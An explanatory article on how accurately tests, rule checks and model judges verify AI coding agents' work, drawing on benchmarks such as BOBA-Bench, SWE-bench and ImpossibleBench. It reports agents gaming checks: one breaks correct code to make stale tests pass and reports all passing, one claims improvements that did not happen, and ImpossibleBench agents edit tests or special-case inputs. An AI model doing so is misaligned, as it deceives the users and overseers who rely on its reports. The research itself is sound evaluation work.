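For all twenty steps to be correct with probability 0.95, each has to be correct with probability 0.95^(1/20), or 0.9974. Putting that into the formula with p = 0.7 gives a maximum false-pass rate of f = 0.0057, so the grader can accept at most about one in 175 wrong pieces of work. With p = 0.2, it can accept only about one in 1,600.

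Few programmers could show that their grader is that good. To be 95 per cent confident that it accepts less than 0.57 per cent of wrong work, a programmer would have to run it on more than 500 pieces of work she knows are wrong, and it would have to reject every one.

#### When the steps are not independent

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that each accepted step has the same chance of being wrong, regardless of what happened at the other steps. This assumption fails in several ways in real projects, not all of which make things worse.

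Mistakes tend to cluster because some projects are harder than others. Suppose the average step is still correct 95.7 per cent of the time, but all the mistakes fall in half of the projects. Runs on the easy half then always succeed, and runs on the hard half succeed about 16 per cent of the time. About 58 per cent of all runs have no mistake, compared with 41 per cent if mistakes were spread evenly. But a programmer with a hard project fares much worse than one would expect from the average rate.

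Graders also have blind spots. If no test covers what happens when two people log in at once, every step that gets this wrong will pass. Adding a second grader helps only if it has different blind spots. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers to one set of mathematics problems were each accepted by at least six of eight model judges. A majority vote among judges makes accepted work more reliable only if it raises the acceptance rate of correct answers by a larger factor than the acceptance rate of wrong ones. Real judges did not meet this condition on those problems.

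A step built on a wrong one is also more likely to go wrong itself. This doesn't affect the 41 per cent, which counts only runs with no mistakes, but it determines how much damage the first mistake does. An agent may also later find and repair a mistake, so the finished project can be right even if some step was wrong. We would need experiments to find out how often either happens.

### Twenty requests with no outside check

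Amazon researchers Cuadron and Gupta (2026) ran that experiment in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*. Their benchmark, BOBA-Bench, has 280 chains of 20 requests each, taken from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. Each request is for a change that the project's developers once made, such as a new function. The developers' own tests for the change serve as the oracle, and the agent never sees them.

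The agent gets the first request, edits the code, runs whatever tests it likes and submits when it believes the work is complete. After each submission, hidden tests for that request and all earlier ones run, but the agent doesn't see the results. The next request starts a new conversation with the code as the agent left it, including any mistakes. The agent doesn't know that it is working on a chain of requests. Each of ten models attempted every chain eight times.

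On average, the agents completed 51 per cent of the chains, meaning that their code passed all the hidden tests after request 20. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, completed 67 per cent and the weakest, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 39 per cent. The agents succeed on about 95 per cent of requests taken one at a time, but within the chains they completed between 66 and 84 per cent, depending on the model.

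The last two figures differ so much partly because failures carry over from one request to later ones. Agents introduced a new failure at only 4,787 of 55,545 requests, or 8.6 per cent. Most of the other requests counted as incomplete appear to have been done on code that still contained an earlier failure.

In these data, the multiplication rule predicts well how often agents complete a chain with no mistake at any point, which they did in 39 per cent of attempts. Until its first mistake in a chain, a model had a roughly constant chance of 3 to 6 per cent of making one at each request. Compounding each model's own rate over twenty requests predicts that between 29 and 57 per cent of its chains stay free of mistakes, depending on the model. The actual figures on the first attempts were between 28 and 56 per cent, and no prediction was more than three points off. The finished code is right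 somewhat more often because agents repaired some mistakes on the way.

Retries, on the other hand, were far from independent. If each attempt at a chain had an independent 51 per cent chance of success, at least one of eight would succeed more than 99 per cent of the time, but only 71 per cent of chains had a success. Different models also often failed at the same point. When two models both failed on a chain, their first failure came at the same request 45 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent expected by chance.

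#### Who wrote the code, and whether anyone checked it

Agents might do worse on chains because they write messy code that is hard to build on. To test this, Cuadron and Gupta had each model attempt the same request from two starting points, one where the developers had written all the earlier code and one where the model had written it, retrying until its code passed the hidden tests for every earlier request. The success rates differed by less than four points for every model, and by one point on average. The comparison leaves out the cases where a model never got its code to pass, and these may be where its code was hardest to build on.

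Another experiment kept the code's author the same and varied whether the code was correct. It started from silent misses, which only the hidden tests had caught. The model continued to the next request as if nothing had gone wrong. Only that request's own tests were scored, so the same fault was not counted twice. On average, the failure rate was 18 percentage points higher than after verified work.

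Some of that increase comes from the requests rather than the broken code, because misses tend to occur in difficult stretches of a project. Cuadron and Gupta therefore repeated the requests for three models, using the developers' own code.

| Failure rate at the next request | After verified work | After a silent miss | Same requests, developers' code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.8% | 21.8% | 13.1% |
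| GPT-6 Astra | 4.3% | 28.5% | 13.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 9.6% | 25.0% | 5.6% |
| GPT-5.6 | 16.9% | 30.4% | not measured |
| GLM-5.2 | 11.9% | 29.3% | not measured |

The difference between the last two columns is the better estimate of how much a silent miss harms the next request. It ranges from 9 to 19 points, though the uncertainty range for Fable 5 includes no effect. The odds of failure also roughly doubled with each additional unrepaired mistake. This is weaker evidence because code with many mistakes comes mostly from chains that were already going badly.

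#### Why the agents did not notice

The agents ran tests before 97 per cent of submissions, using tests they had written or found in the project. Of the submissions that followed a passing run, 8.3 per cent were wrong, compared with 8.6 per cent of all submissions. In the formula, s and f were almost equal, so a pass barely changed the odds that a submission was correct. The tests may still have helped the agents find mistakes while they worked.

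One chain, from the lkml project, shows how a bad test can lead an agent to break correct code. Fable 5 had correctly written a function that prints a name followed by a space and a brace. Two requests later, in a new conversation, it had to add a separate function for lists. When it ran the project's visible tests, two old ones failed because they expected a colon after the name. The agent noted that this was outside its task, but added the colon anyway so that every test would pass, and reported that all 87 did. The colon broke the behaviour that the earlier requests had asked for, though the agent happened to repair the damage three requests later. The benchmark partly caused this, because the developers had updated those two tests and the benchmark kept the update hidden. But stale tests are common in real projects too, and the nine other models left the function alone.

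The most common kind of first failure was breaking existing behaviour, and the agent usually broke something it had written itself in a conversation it could no longer see. Depending on the model, only 14 to 33 per cent of the tests that failed during a chain ever passed again, and those that did nearly always passed within the next request or two.

#### A second agent as reviewer

When an agent can't tell that its own work is wrong, a second agent may not be much help. Cuadron and Gupta collected 1,090 wrong implementations from the chains and paired each with a correct implementation of the same request by the same model. Each of the ten models then reviewed all 2,180. Reviewers could write and run tests, and did not know which model had written the code. They were right 53 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

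As graders, the Claude, GLM and Kimi models accepted between 77 and 95 per cent of the wrong implementations, while the three GPT models rejected between 41 and 58 per cent of the correct ones. Opus 5.5 was the best at telling correct implementations from wrong ones, but it accepted 77 per cent of the wrong ones (f) along with about 92 per cent of the correct ones (s). If 70 per cent of the work is correct to begin with, then by the formula about 74 per cent of the work Opus 5.5 accepts is correct.

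This test was hard for a reviewer because all the wrong implementations had been submitted as complete, so most of the obvious mistakes were already gone. But a reviewer in an unattended run faces the same difficulty, because it also sees the work only after the agent is satisfied with it.

#### One message from outside

In the last experiment, the agent got a message whenever the hidden tests failed after any of the first 19 requests. The message said only that external verification had failed and asked for a repair. The agent had one round to fix the problem before the next request. Average chain completion rose from 51 to 59 per cent. The ten models gained between 1 and 22 points, though three of the gains could have been due to chance. The repair rounds also increased the share of chains in which a previously passing test failed at some stage, by 3 to 9 points.

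Separate runs, in which the agent kept one conversation for the whole chain, help to explain the gain:

- After a successful repair, the next request failed about as rarely as it did after work that had been right from the start.
- Starting a new conversation on the broken code, without the message, did not help.
- Naming the failed tests raised the share of misses that the agent repaired in one round from about 30 to 46 per cent, for the two models that Cuadron and Gupta tried it on.
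- When they also rejected one correct submission in ten at random, completion fell by at most two points. Rejecting every second one cancelled most of the benefit and used up about a third of all the model calls.

The message came from the hidden tests, so this is what a nearly perfect grader can achieve, and about four chains in ten were still incomplete. The benchmark continues after a failed repair because its purpose is to measure what follows, but a real loop with such a grader could stop and report that it was stuck. The programmer would then have an unfinished project instead of one that only looked finished.

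#### How far the results carry

BOBA-Bench covers only Python, and half of its projects had fewer than about 425 lines of code when their first chain began. Each chain has twenty requests, but in a typical chain, at most six form a sequence in which each request uses something the one before it introduced. The main results come from a single harness, the program that connects a model to its tools. A smaller trial of four models with three other harnesses gave no better completion rates.

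The quality of the requests is a more serious worry. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the specifications from the developers' tests, and three other models checked them, but no person has reviewed them yet. When a model re-examined the failures that looked like the benchmark's fault, it attributed 795 of the 4,787 failures to hidden tests that were stricter than the specification or contradicted it. If that is right, the benchmark's own grader was wrong in about one failure in six, and the agents were somewhat more reliable than the headline result suggests. This affects the comparisons between settings less, since the same tests graded both sides.

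*LOOPSBENCH* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a second benchmark of long, dependent work, gives similar evidence. It has 112 larger tasks in eight programming languages, and keeps the tests for finished parts in force while the agent works on later ones. The best combination, Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code with an outer loop, completed 25 per cent of the tasks, compared with 17 per cent without the loop. With every kind of loop tested, agents broke parts that had worked before. The agents could read the attached tests, although nobody told them which parts had passed. Missing checks alone therefore can't explain the low completion rates, because some of the work was too hard for the agents, and the benchmark can't separate the two causes.

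## How accurate tests and model judges are

To use the acceptance formula, a programmer has to know how often her grader accepts correct work and how often it accepts wrong work. For software tests, most published measurements come from SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark of bugs that developers had already fixed in 12 open-source Python projects. An agent gets a description of a bug and the code from before the fix. Its change to the code, called a patch, has to pass two sets of hidden tests. One set failed before the developers' fix, and the other checks that nothing else has broken.

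The developers wrote these tests to confirm their own fix, so the tests may reject another fix that works just as well. In 2024 OpenAI tried to remove problems whose tests rejected valid fixes. Three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and the company kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

### Tests that reject correct work

The screening missed a lot. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers re-examined the 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them:

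- In 35.5 per cent, the tests demanded one particular implementation. The tests for one problem import a function called `get_annotation`, which the bug description never mentions, so a working patch without a function of that name fails at once.
- In 18.8 per cent, the tests checked behaviour that the description left out. In one case the developers had fixed three bugs together, and the tests covered all three but the description only one.
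- The remaining 5.1 per cent had other flaws.

The figure of 59.4 per cent applies only to the 138 problems OpenAI audited. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), a review of how researchers judge patches, points out that OpenAI chose these problems because a model had failed them. OpenAI found 82 of them flawed, which is 16 per cent of the benchmark's 500 problems, and did not examine the other 362 in this audit. Epoch AI, a research institute, had estimated that 5 to 10 per cent of the problems were flawed. OpenAI's selection also tends to miss the opposite flaw, tests that are too weak, because models usually pass those problems.

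In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) checked all 500 problems for tests that are too strict. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol read each problem's description and tests and judged whether every reasonable fix would pass. Both models flagged 23 per cent of the problems. One flagged problem is to stop a date field from crashing when someone enters an enormous year. Its tests require the field to return exactly "0-0-0", which nobody could infer from the description.

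The 30 best agents solved an average of 31 per cent of the flagged problems and 88 per cent of the others. To check whether the flagged problems were just harder, Aggarwal and Hu had a model loosen the tests for those problems and then regraded 2,186 patches that had failed, of which 61 per cent now passed. Some of those patches may still be wrong, because when they forced the model to loosen the tests for problems that neither judge had flagged, 29 per cent of the failed patches also passed.

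In February OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer and harder benchmark, as a replacement, but it withdrew the recommendation in July in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter had flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. After agents examined these tasks, a researcher made the final decisions and counted 200 as broken, or 27.4 per cent of the benchmark. In a separate review, with five engineers assigned to each task, the count was 249, or 34.1 per cent. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had let through, so the true share could be higher. Aggarwal and Hu's judges flagged 35 per cent of the same benchmark for strict tests alone.

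These rates probably overstate the problem for an overnight run. SWE-bench hides its tests, but an agent repairing a login module can usually read the tests it has to pass and match the function names they use. A strict test then does little harm unless it requires incorrect behavior.

### Tests that accept wrong work

*SWE-ABS* (2026) added tests to SWE-bench Verified to find out how many of its passes were false. It first added tests for parts of the changed code that the original tests never ran. It then generated plausible but wrong patches that the original tests accepted, and added tests to reject them. The stronger tests rejected about one in five (2,184 of 11,041) of the patches by leading agents that had passed the original tests.

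Some of those rejections may be mistakes. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* reports that the researchers inspected their new tests before the main evaluation and found that, in 53 of the 500 tasks, some tests required a peculiarity of the developers' own patch. They rewrote or removed these tests, but stricter tests always risk rejecting correct work.

Checking that a new test isn't too strict takes examples of different correct solutions, which are often missing. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026), researchers found 484 wrong patches that had passed the tests in SWE-Gym, a collection of training tasks. They kept a new test only if it accepted the developers' patch and every other passing patch they had not found to be wrong. The new tests caught 264 of the 484 wrong patches. For 81 tasks the researchers could not add a test, mostly because every passing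 patch except the developers' own was wrong, which left no other correct solution to check a new test against.

Code can also pass its tests and still be unfit for use. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project. Without knowing whether a person or a model had written each patch, they reviewed 265 patches that five models had written and that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests, along with 47 human patches that their projects had accepted. They approved only 68 per cent of the human patches. Even relative to that baseline, they would have turned down about half of the models' patches. Some of the rejected patches were badly written, and others broke other code or failed to fix the bug.

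The models date from 2024 and 2025, and none could revise its patch after a reviewer's comments, as a human contributor would. METR therefore claims only that a test score overstates how much of the agents' work is ready to use, not that agents are unable to satisfy maintainers.

The maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that the tests had rejected, covering 27 bugs, and found a wrongly rejected patch for only one bug. That is hard to reconcile with Aggarwal and Hu's 61 per cent, but the sample is small and the two studies judged correctness differently. A patch may pass loosened tests even though no maintainer would merge it, so a measured error rate depends on who or what decides which work is correct.

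#### One wrong number

Checks on office documents can be much weaker than checks on code. In *Who Grades the Graders?* (2026), Shi, Sharma and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that sells this kind of work, tested 603 checking programs they had written with coding models. The programs check the results of tasks in fields such as finance and law, where an agent operates a computer as an office worker would. All 603 gave the reference answer full marks.

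For 38 of these tasks, they then corrupted the most important number in the finished document. No document failed its check, and 25 still got full marks. In the other 13 cases, the check registered the error but averaged it with so many other items that the score fell by between 0.4 and 10.7 per cent. Shi and colleagues recommend making the most important facts pass-or-fail, so that a wrong headline figure fails the whole document.

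Scale has a commercial interest in concluding that graders need expert attention. Outsiders also can't easily repeat the test, because the tasks come from Scale's own training data. On the other hand, the checks that failed were the company's own.

The opposite mistake occurs in OSWorld 2.0, a public benchmark of computer use. One task requires an agent to read emails, find an approval letter among decoys and compile a checklist from ten files. The grader compares the result with one reference file and gives a score of 0 or 1. A leading model scored 0, and two weaker models scored 1.

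### Rules that match words

A rule from the second level of Macedo's ladder gives the same verdict every time, but it often tests only for words, not their meaning. In *ASCEND*, Liu, Herath and Petersen (2026) measured both kinds of error for a program that checks jobs before an agent submits them to a university's shared computers. They wrote 30 jobs that broke a rule. The program rejected 29 and held the other for a person to approve. But it also rejected 3 of 14 legitimate jobs, because it matched forbidden words in comments or documentation that warned against a forbidden action.

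A rule that searches for a word can also match text it shouldn't. *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation* (2026) audited a rule that searched Chinese text for a word meaning "human". In 87 per cent of its matches, the word was part of the longer word for "AI".

The researchers also found in the field that the raw return rate would have been a misleading grader, because it would have rewarded failure. Users returned within seven days more often after the agent had failed (79.1 per cent) than when it hadn't (60.4 per cent). When the researchers stopped counting users who had come back to redo the task, the rate was no longer higher after a failure.

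### Model judges tend to approve

A model judge can assess work that no test or rule covers, but it is usually too lenient. Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Think in Two Steps*, call this tendency agreement bias. They collected records of agents attempting about 1,300 tasks in web browsers, desktop programs and robotics. A typical task was to add the cheapest opaque phone case to a shopping cart. Models from more than 13 families then judged from the screenshots and actions whether the agent had succeeded. The researchers tried at least 28 designs of prompt and scoring scale. Scripts with direct access to the true state of the shop or computer provided the correct verdicts for comparison. The researchers repaired faulty scripts for the web tasks, and the repaired scripts agreed almost perfectly with human labels.

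Some judges detected only 50 per cent of the failures, so their false-pass rate was 50 per cent. A judge like that can still seem accurate if it recognises nearly all the successes. Suppose it accepts 90 per cent of correct work and 50 per cent of wrong work. If the agent gets 70 per cent of its tasks right, 81 per cent of the work that passes is correct, by the acceptance formula.

Neither having the judge reason more nor taking majority votes removed the bias. The bias was worse when the judge could answer only success or failure, and it grew with the capability gap between agent and judge. Claude Code's `/goal` has both features, since a small, fast model decides whether a larger one has met the condition. However, Andrade and colleagues did not test `/goal`, and checking whether "0 failures" appears in a transcript is far easier than judging a series of screenshots.

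It helped to have the judge write down what success would look like when it had seen only the task and the opening screenshot. The judge then compared the agent's record with that description. This improved the detection of failures by up to 25 percentage points and overall accuracy by up to 14.

A judge can also give different scores to identical work. Shi and colleagues gave their judge three copies of one output, and it returned scores of 0, 0.125 and 0.175. Accuracy also depends on the judge's instructions. When Aggarwal and Hu replaced their detailed prompt with a single paragraph, the share of faulty tests that their two judges together found fell from 81 to 72 per cent, and the share of sound tests they wrongly flagged rose from 3 to 6 per cent.

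#### Judges compared with engineers

Current models match human graders more closely under better conditions. *sudo L7* (Heiner, Niebres and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark from the company Surge AI, for which senior engineers wrote the tasks and a list of criteria for each one. Three models judged attempts at such tasks one criterion at a time, and two engineers did the same for five of the tasks. The table compares each grader with the first engineer.

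| | Same verdict on a criterion (293 verdicts) | Same choice of the better attempt (15 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Second engineer | 85% | 14 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 85% | 14 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 86% | 13 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 86% | 9 |

The agreement may be higher than it would have been with independent labels, because the engineers saw the three models' verdict before giving their own whenever it was unanimous. The table also doesn't include GPT-6 Sol, the model that grades the published benchmark.

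Graders who agree on 85 per cent of single criteria can still often disagree about whether an attempt passes, because it must meet every important criterion, and each task has about six. If disagreements were independent, two graders would agree on all six only 38 per cent of the time. Disagreements probably cluster on the same attempts, so the true figure should be higher. The same calculation applies to the two engineers, so there may be no single right verdict for a judge to match on work of this kind.

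### When the judge cannot see the result

Some goals depend on results that a judge cannot see in the material it reads. In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Park and Choi (2026) built a loop in which an agent kept revising a piece of work whose value depended on how simulated users responded to it, but the agent had no access to the simulation. The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 rounds, but the measured result stayed the same or got worse in 56 per cent of them.

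Park and Choi varied who decided whether to keep a change. When the agent decided, it kept every change, and its final version was 19 per cent below its best. A strong model judge did not solve the problem, although it read the whole text, the latest change and its own past verdicts. Of the changes it accepted, 44 per cent had made the result worse, and it rejected 38 per cent of the real improvements. Results were better when the simulation decided than when the agent did. They were almost as good when the agent learned only whether its change had been good enough as when it also saw the measurements.

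On a second task, where the text itself showed whether the work met its specification, the same judge no longer accepted changes that had failed to improve the text. The judge was evidently capable enough, and had gone wrong on the first task because nothing it read included the users' responses. The percentages are only rough, because this was a pilot by two independent researchers with a single agent and simulated users. But the same reasoning applies to the onboarding page, since a judge can't tell from reading it whether customers finish setting up their accounts.

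A judge can also score work wrongly because it receives only part of it. Shi and colleagues' judge gave a perfect financial memo a score of 0.5 because the program that prepared the memo for grading extracted only the text and left out the charts. The judge still marked the criteria about the charts as met, while noting that it could not verify them. Once a vision model described the charts, the memo scored 0.98, and the judge could also fail a memo in which one bar of a chart showed a loss as a gain.

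### A judge with the agent's blind spots

Suppose the programmer asks for the login to lock an account after ten wrong guesses. The agent counts guesses separately for each browser session, so an attacker can get ten more by opening a new session. A judge from the same family of models learned from much the same text, so it may well read the request the same way and approve the code. The judge's average false-pass rate would then understate how often it passes this agent's faulty code, because its errors are correlated with the agent's.

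The evidence that a judge misses the same bugs as an agent from its own model family is mostly indirect. Park and Choi cite two studies of which texts model judges prefer, but neither tested whether they miss the same bugs. Zheng and colleagues (2023) found that model judges prefer answers similar to their own, and Panickssery and colleagues (2024) found that this preference is stronger in models that are better at recognising their own text. Agreement bias also persisted when the agent and judge were different models, so a shared family can't be its only cause. In BOBA-Bench, some chains made several models fail at the same request, which suggests that models from different companies share some weaknesses.

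Toolmakers recommend three precautions: a separate context, tools for the judge, and a second model.

A judge with a separate context doesn't read the agent's explanation of why the work is right. The best evidence that this matters comes from Andrade and colleagues, whose judge improved when it described success before seeing what the agent had done. But a separate context doesn't give a model knowledge it lacks. Cuadron and Gupta's reviewers also hadn't seen the code before, and they were right only slightly more than half the time.

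A judge with tools can run the code itself instead of taking the agent's word for the result. But BOBA-Bench's reviewers also had tools, so tools are not enough if the judge doesn't know what to look for. The graders in Heiner and colleagues' benchmark can run code too, but they work from an engineer's criteria and from notes that point to the relevant files and lines. This guidance may explain much of why they did better, though BOBA-Bench's wrong code was also unusually hard to spot.

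For a second model, Aggarwal and Hu's study allows a direct comparison, on tests that earlier audits or agents' results had shown to be faulty or sound:

| | Faulty tests found | Sound tests wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol alone | 94% | 18% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 alone | 89% | 4% |
| Only if both flag the test | 89% | 4% |

Adding Claude as a second judge alongside GPT removed most of the false alarms, but adding GPT to Claude changed nothing. It is therefore better to measure each judge separately before paying for both.

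### How to test a grader

A grader can be tested on cases where the correct answer is already known. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) did this for 580 coding tasks before any agent attempted them, using Macedo's precaution of running each check on both the broken and the repaired code. The developers' patch passed every time, and the unrepaired code passed on only one task, which was then removed.

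This control is easy to run, and it catches graders that are simply broken. It reveals little about subtler errors, because a check can distinguish a perfect document from a blank one and still miss a wrong number. All 603 of Scale's checks had accepted the reference answer. A better test is to give graders work that is almost right.

#### Seeded faults

One way to get work that is known to be wrong is to damage a correct solution on purpose. Liu and colleagues did this to test an oracle for a program that simulates how heat spreads. They planted ten faults of the kind that such programs really have, and also made three harmless changes. At first the oracle caught six of the ten faults. Three of the four misses came from mistakes in planting the faults. The fourth was a real gap in the oracle, which had relaxed its tolerance when the program silently switched to less precise arithmetic. After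 they set the required precision in advance, the oracle caught all ten faults and accepted the three harmless changes.

Planted faults may be easier to catch than the ones that remain in an agent's submitted work, so wrong patches that agents have actually produced are better for checking how accurate tests are. *SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collects 82,579 patches from agents' attempts at 619 tasks and uses them to score sets of tests on whether they accept the correct patches and reject the wrong ones.

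#### Known good and bad cases

A grader also needs to be tested on varied correct solutions, or nobody will notice if it rejects unusual ones. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends testing both cases where a behaviour should occur and cases where it shouldn't. It also warns that when a capable model fails a task on every one of many attempts, the problem is usually in the task or its grader.

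Liu and colleagues almost published a false result because their grader handled one format better than another. They were comparing two ways for an agent to prepare jobs for a shared computer. With their own system, ASCEND, the agent filled in a structured form, while a general coding agent with the same documentation wrote shell scripts. The grader accepted all ten of ASCEND's jobs but only six of the general agent's ten.

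They then found five faults in the grader, all of which penalized only scripts. For example, the grader failed to follow file locations that a script assembled from variables, whereas a form gives the location literally. With the faults corrected, both agents scored ten out of ten, which showed that the advantage of forty percentage points had come entirely from the grader.

#### Held-out cases

Liu and colleagues then tried the corrected grader on 17 submissions. It rejected all 11 bad ones and accepted five of the six good ones. They point out that they had corrected it by studying its mistakes on real outputs, so it may now handle only those forms of mistake well. To rule this out, they would need cases that played no part in the corrections. Aggarwal and Hu had such cases, because they refined their prompt on 138 tasks, froze it, and scored it once on 206 others.

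The sample is also small. Even if the 11 bad submissions were representative, a grader that rejected all of them could still have a false-pass rate of up to about 24 per cent.

The programmer with the login module can check her tests this way before she goes home. She makes 20 copies of a working login and plants a different fault in each, such as accepting any password or forgetting the user when the page reloads. She also writes a second correct version with differently worded error messages. Suppose the tests accept both correct versions and reject 18 of the faulty ones. Her best estimate of the false-pass rate is 10 per cent, but with only 20 cases it could be as high as 28 per cent. If the agent gets 70 per cent of such jobs right and the tests accept 95 per cent of correct work, a login that passes has a 96 per cent chance of working if the false-pass rate is 10 per cent, but only 89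 per cent if it is 28. She can write new tests for the two faults that got through, but she will have to plant new faults to measure the improvement.

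## What happens when agents optimise against the grader

The programmer chose her 20 faults without trying to get them past the tests. An agent working overnight can usually read the tests, and it has to keep working and rerunning them until they pass. If it can't find a correct repair, it may find a wrong one that the tests accept, such as a login function that recognises only the one username the tests use. That would be reward hacking, and she can't use her 20 planted faults to estimate how often it will happen.

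A grader's false-pass rate therefore depends on the kind of wrong work it receives. Suppose the agent still gets 700 of 1,000 repairs right, and the tests accept 665 of those. Of the 300 wrong repairs, 133 are now shortcuts fitted to the tests, and all of them pass. The other 167 are ordinary mistakes, and a tenth of them pass, as before. The tests now accept about 150 wrong repairs, so the false-pass rate has risen from 0.10 to 0.50 even though the tests are the same. By the acceptance formula, accepted work is now correct about 82 per cent of the time instead of 96. Twenty dependent steps all succeed about 2 per cent of the time instead of 41.

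### When a proxy can be hacked

A test suite is a proxy, something measurable that stands in for what a person wants. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a better score on a proxy can go with a worse result. Their setting is reinforcement learning, the kind of training in which a model learns from rewards. A policy, π, is a complete rule for choosing actions, and J(π) is the total reward it can expect to earn. The true reward and the proxy are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ for which

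J_true(π) < J_true(π′) and J_proxy(π) > J_proxy(π′)

Switching from π′ to π then raises the score and lowers the real value. Under this definition, a pass/fail gate is hackable exactly when it accepts something worse than something it rejects. The login tests are hackable if they accept the function that recognises only one username and reject a nearly finished login with one badly worded error message.

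Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definition with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms but is worth less to the owner. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is not hackable, even though it leaves out the kitchen, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another while being worth less to the owner.

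That safety disappears once the robot can act at random. A robot that always cleans only the attic scores 1 and is worth 1. One that always cleans the kitchen, and cleans the attic nine days in ten, scores 0.9 but is worth 1.9. More generally, Skalse and colleagues prove that when the set of policies includes every small variation on some policy, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all the policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. Restricting the set to policies that score nearly as high as possible doesn't help.

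Under a second theorem, any finite set of policies has an unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a condition in this theorem, which fails for some very small sets, such as a set of only two policies. The theorem guarantees only that such a proxy exists, so someone still has to find it.

A proxy is hackable if an agent could exploit it, but Skalse and colleagues stress that this is far from guaranteeing that the agent will. They also concede that their definition may be too strict, because it covers cases that nobody needs to worry about. For example, the reward for a dishwashing robot would count as hackable if the robot could solve climate change instead, because doing so would score badly on dishes. The researchers conclude that people have to prevent hacking by limiting what the agent can do or how hard it optimises,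 or else avoid optimising a reward at all.

### Quality that rises and then falls

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens as a model optimises harder against a proxy. The proxy was a reward model, a language model trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer. Because human labels are expensive, they used a large reward model in place of people and treated its scores as the true ones. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained the smaller proxy models on those labels.

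They then optimised a language model against each proxy in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, the scores change the model itself. In both cases the true score first rose and then fell while the proxy's score kept rising. Two formulas fitted the true score well:

- Best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(α − βd)
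- Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here d measures how far the outputs have moved from those of the original model (the square root of the KL divergence), and α and β depend on the proxy. The first curve is a parabola. True quality peaks at d = α/2β, and at twice that distance the answers are no better than before any optimisation. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from experiments with up to 1,000 answers per question, then used it to predict the results for up to 60,000. The extra answers raise d only modestly, from about 2.4 to 3.2.

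Random errors in a proxy would not normally cause this decline in true quality. Suppose a score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution with the same spread. On average, half of any gain in the score is then real. The best-scoring work will be worse than its score suggests, but optimising for a higher score will still improve true quality. Since true quality fell, either the noise did not fit these assumptions or the proxy made systematic errors on the kind of answers that optimisation finds.

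Larger proxies and more training data gave better results, although a proxy trained on fewer than about 2,000 labelled pairs hardly improved on guessing. A penalty for moving too far from the original model only had the same effect as stopping optimisation earlier. A larger language model gained less from optimisation than a smaller one, but its true quality peaked at almost the same distance from the original model.

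The same curve appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to methods that train a model directly on people's preferences, using GPT-4's judgments to measure quality. Quality still declined after correcting for answer length. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) treats the amount of preference data as a separate budget from how far the model moves, since a proxy learned from little data may support only a little optimisation.

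These experiments use a continuous score and short written answers, so the formulas won't predict when an overnight run will go wrong. The nearest equivalent in such a run is the retry loop, which also produces many attempts and keeps one that passes the grader. Unlike Gao and colleagues' models, an agent can also read the grader and edit it.

### Tests that no honest work can pass

It is hard to tell from a pass whether the agent solved the task or found a shortcut. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by using tests that no correct solution can pass, so every pass must come from a shortcut. Its tasks are bug fixes from SWE-bench Verified and short programming puzzles from LiveCodeBench, with tests that a model changed to contradict the task's description. In one version, a single expected answer is wrong. For example, a function must return 3 when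 the description says it should return 2. In the other version, the tests require both answers at once.

Zhong and colleagues told the agents to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was faulty. The agents could read and edit the tests and submit up to ten times. GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the bug fixes whose tests contained one wrong answer and 54 per cent of those whose tests contained contradictory answers, but only 2.9 per cent of the puzzles with one wrong answer. On the bug fixes with contradictory answers, Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50 per cent and o3 passed 49 per cent. Every pass here is false, so these percentages are false-pass rates, and the rise to 0.50 in the login example is plausible for an agent that can't do the job honestly.

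The agents passed in four ways. They edited the tests or wrote code that recognised the test's input. They also wrote functions that counted how often the test had called them and returned a different answer the second time, and created objects that count as equal to whatever the test compares them with. Claude models mostly edited the tests, while GPT-5 and o3 used all four methods.

Agents cheated more on impossible versions of easy tasks than on impossible versions of hard ones, perhaps because even a shortcut requires understanding the code. More capable models generally cheated more often, but among Anthropic's models, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less often than the older Sonnet 3.7.

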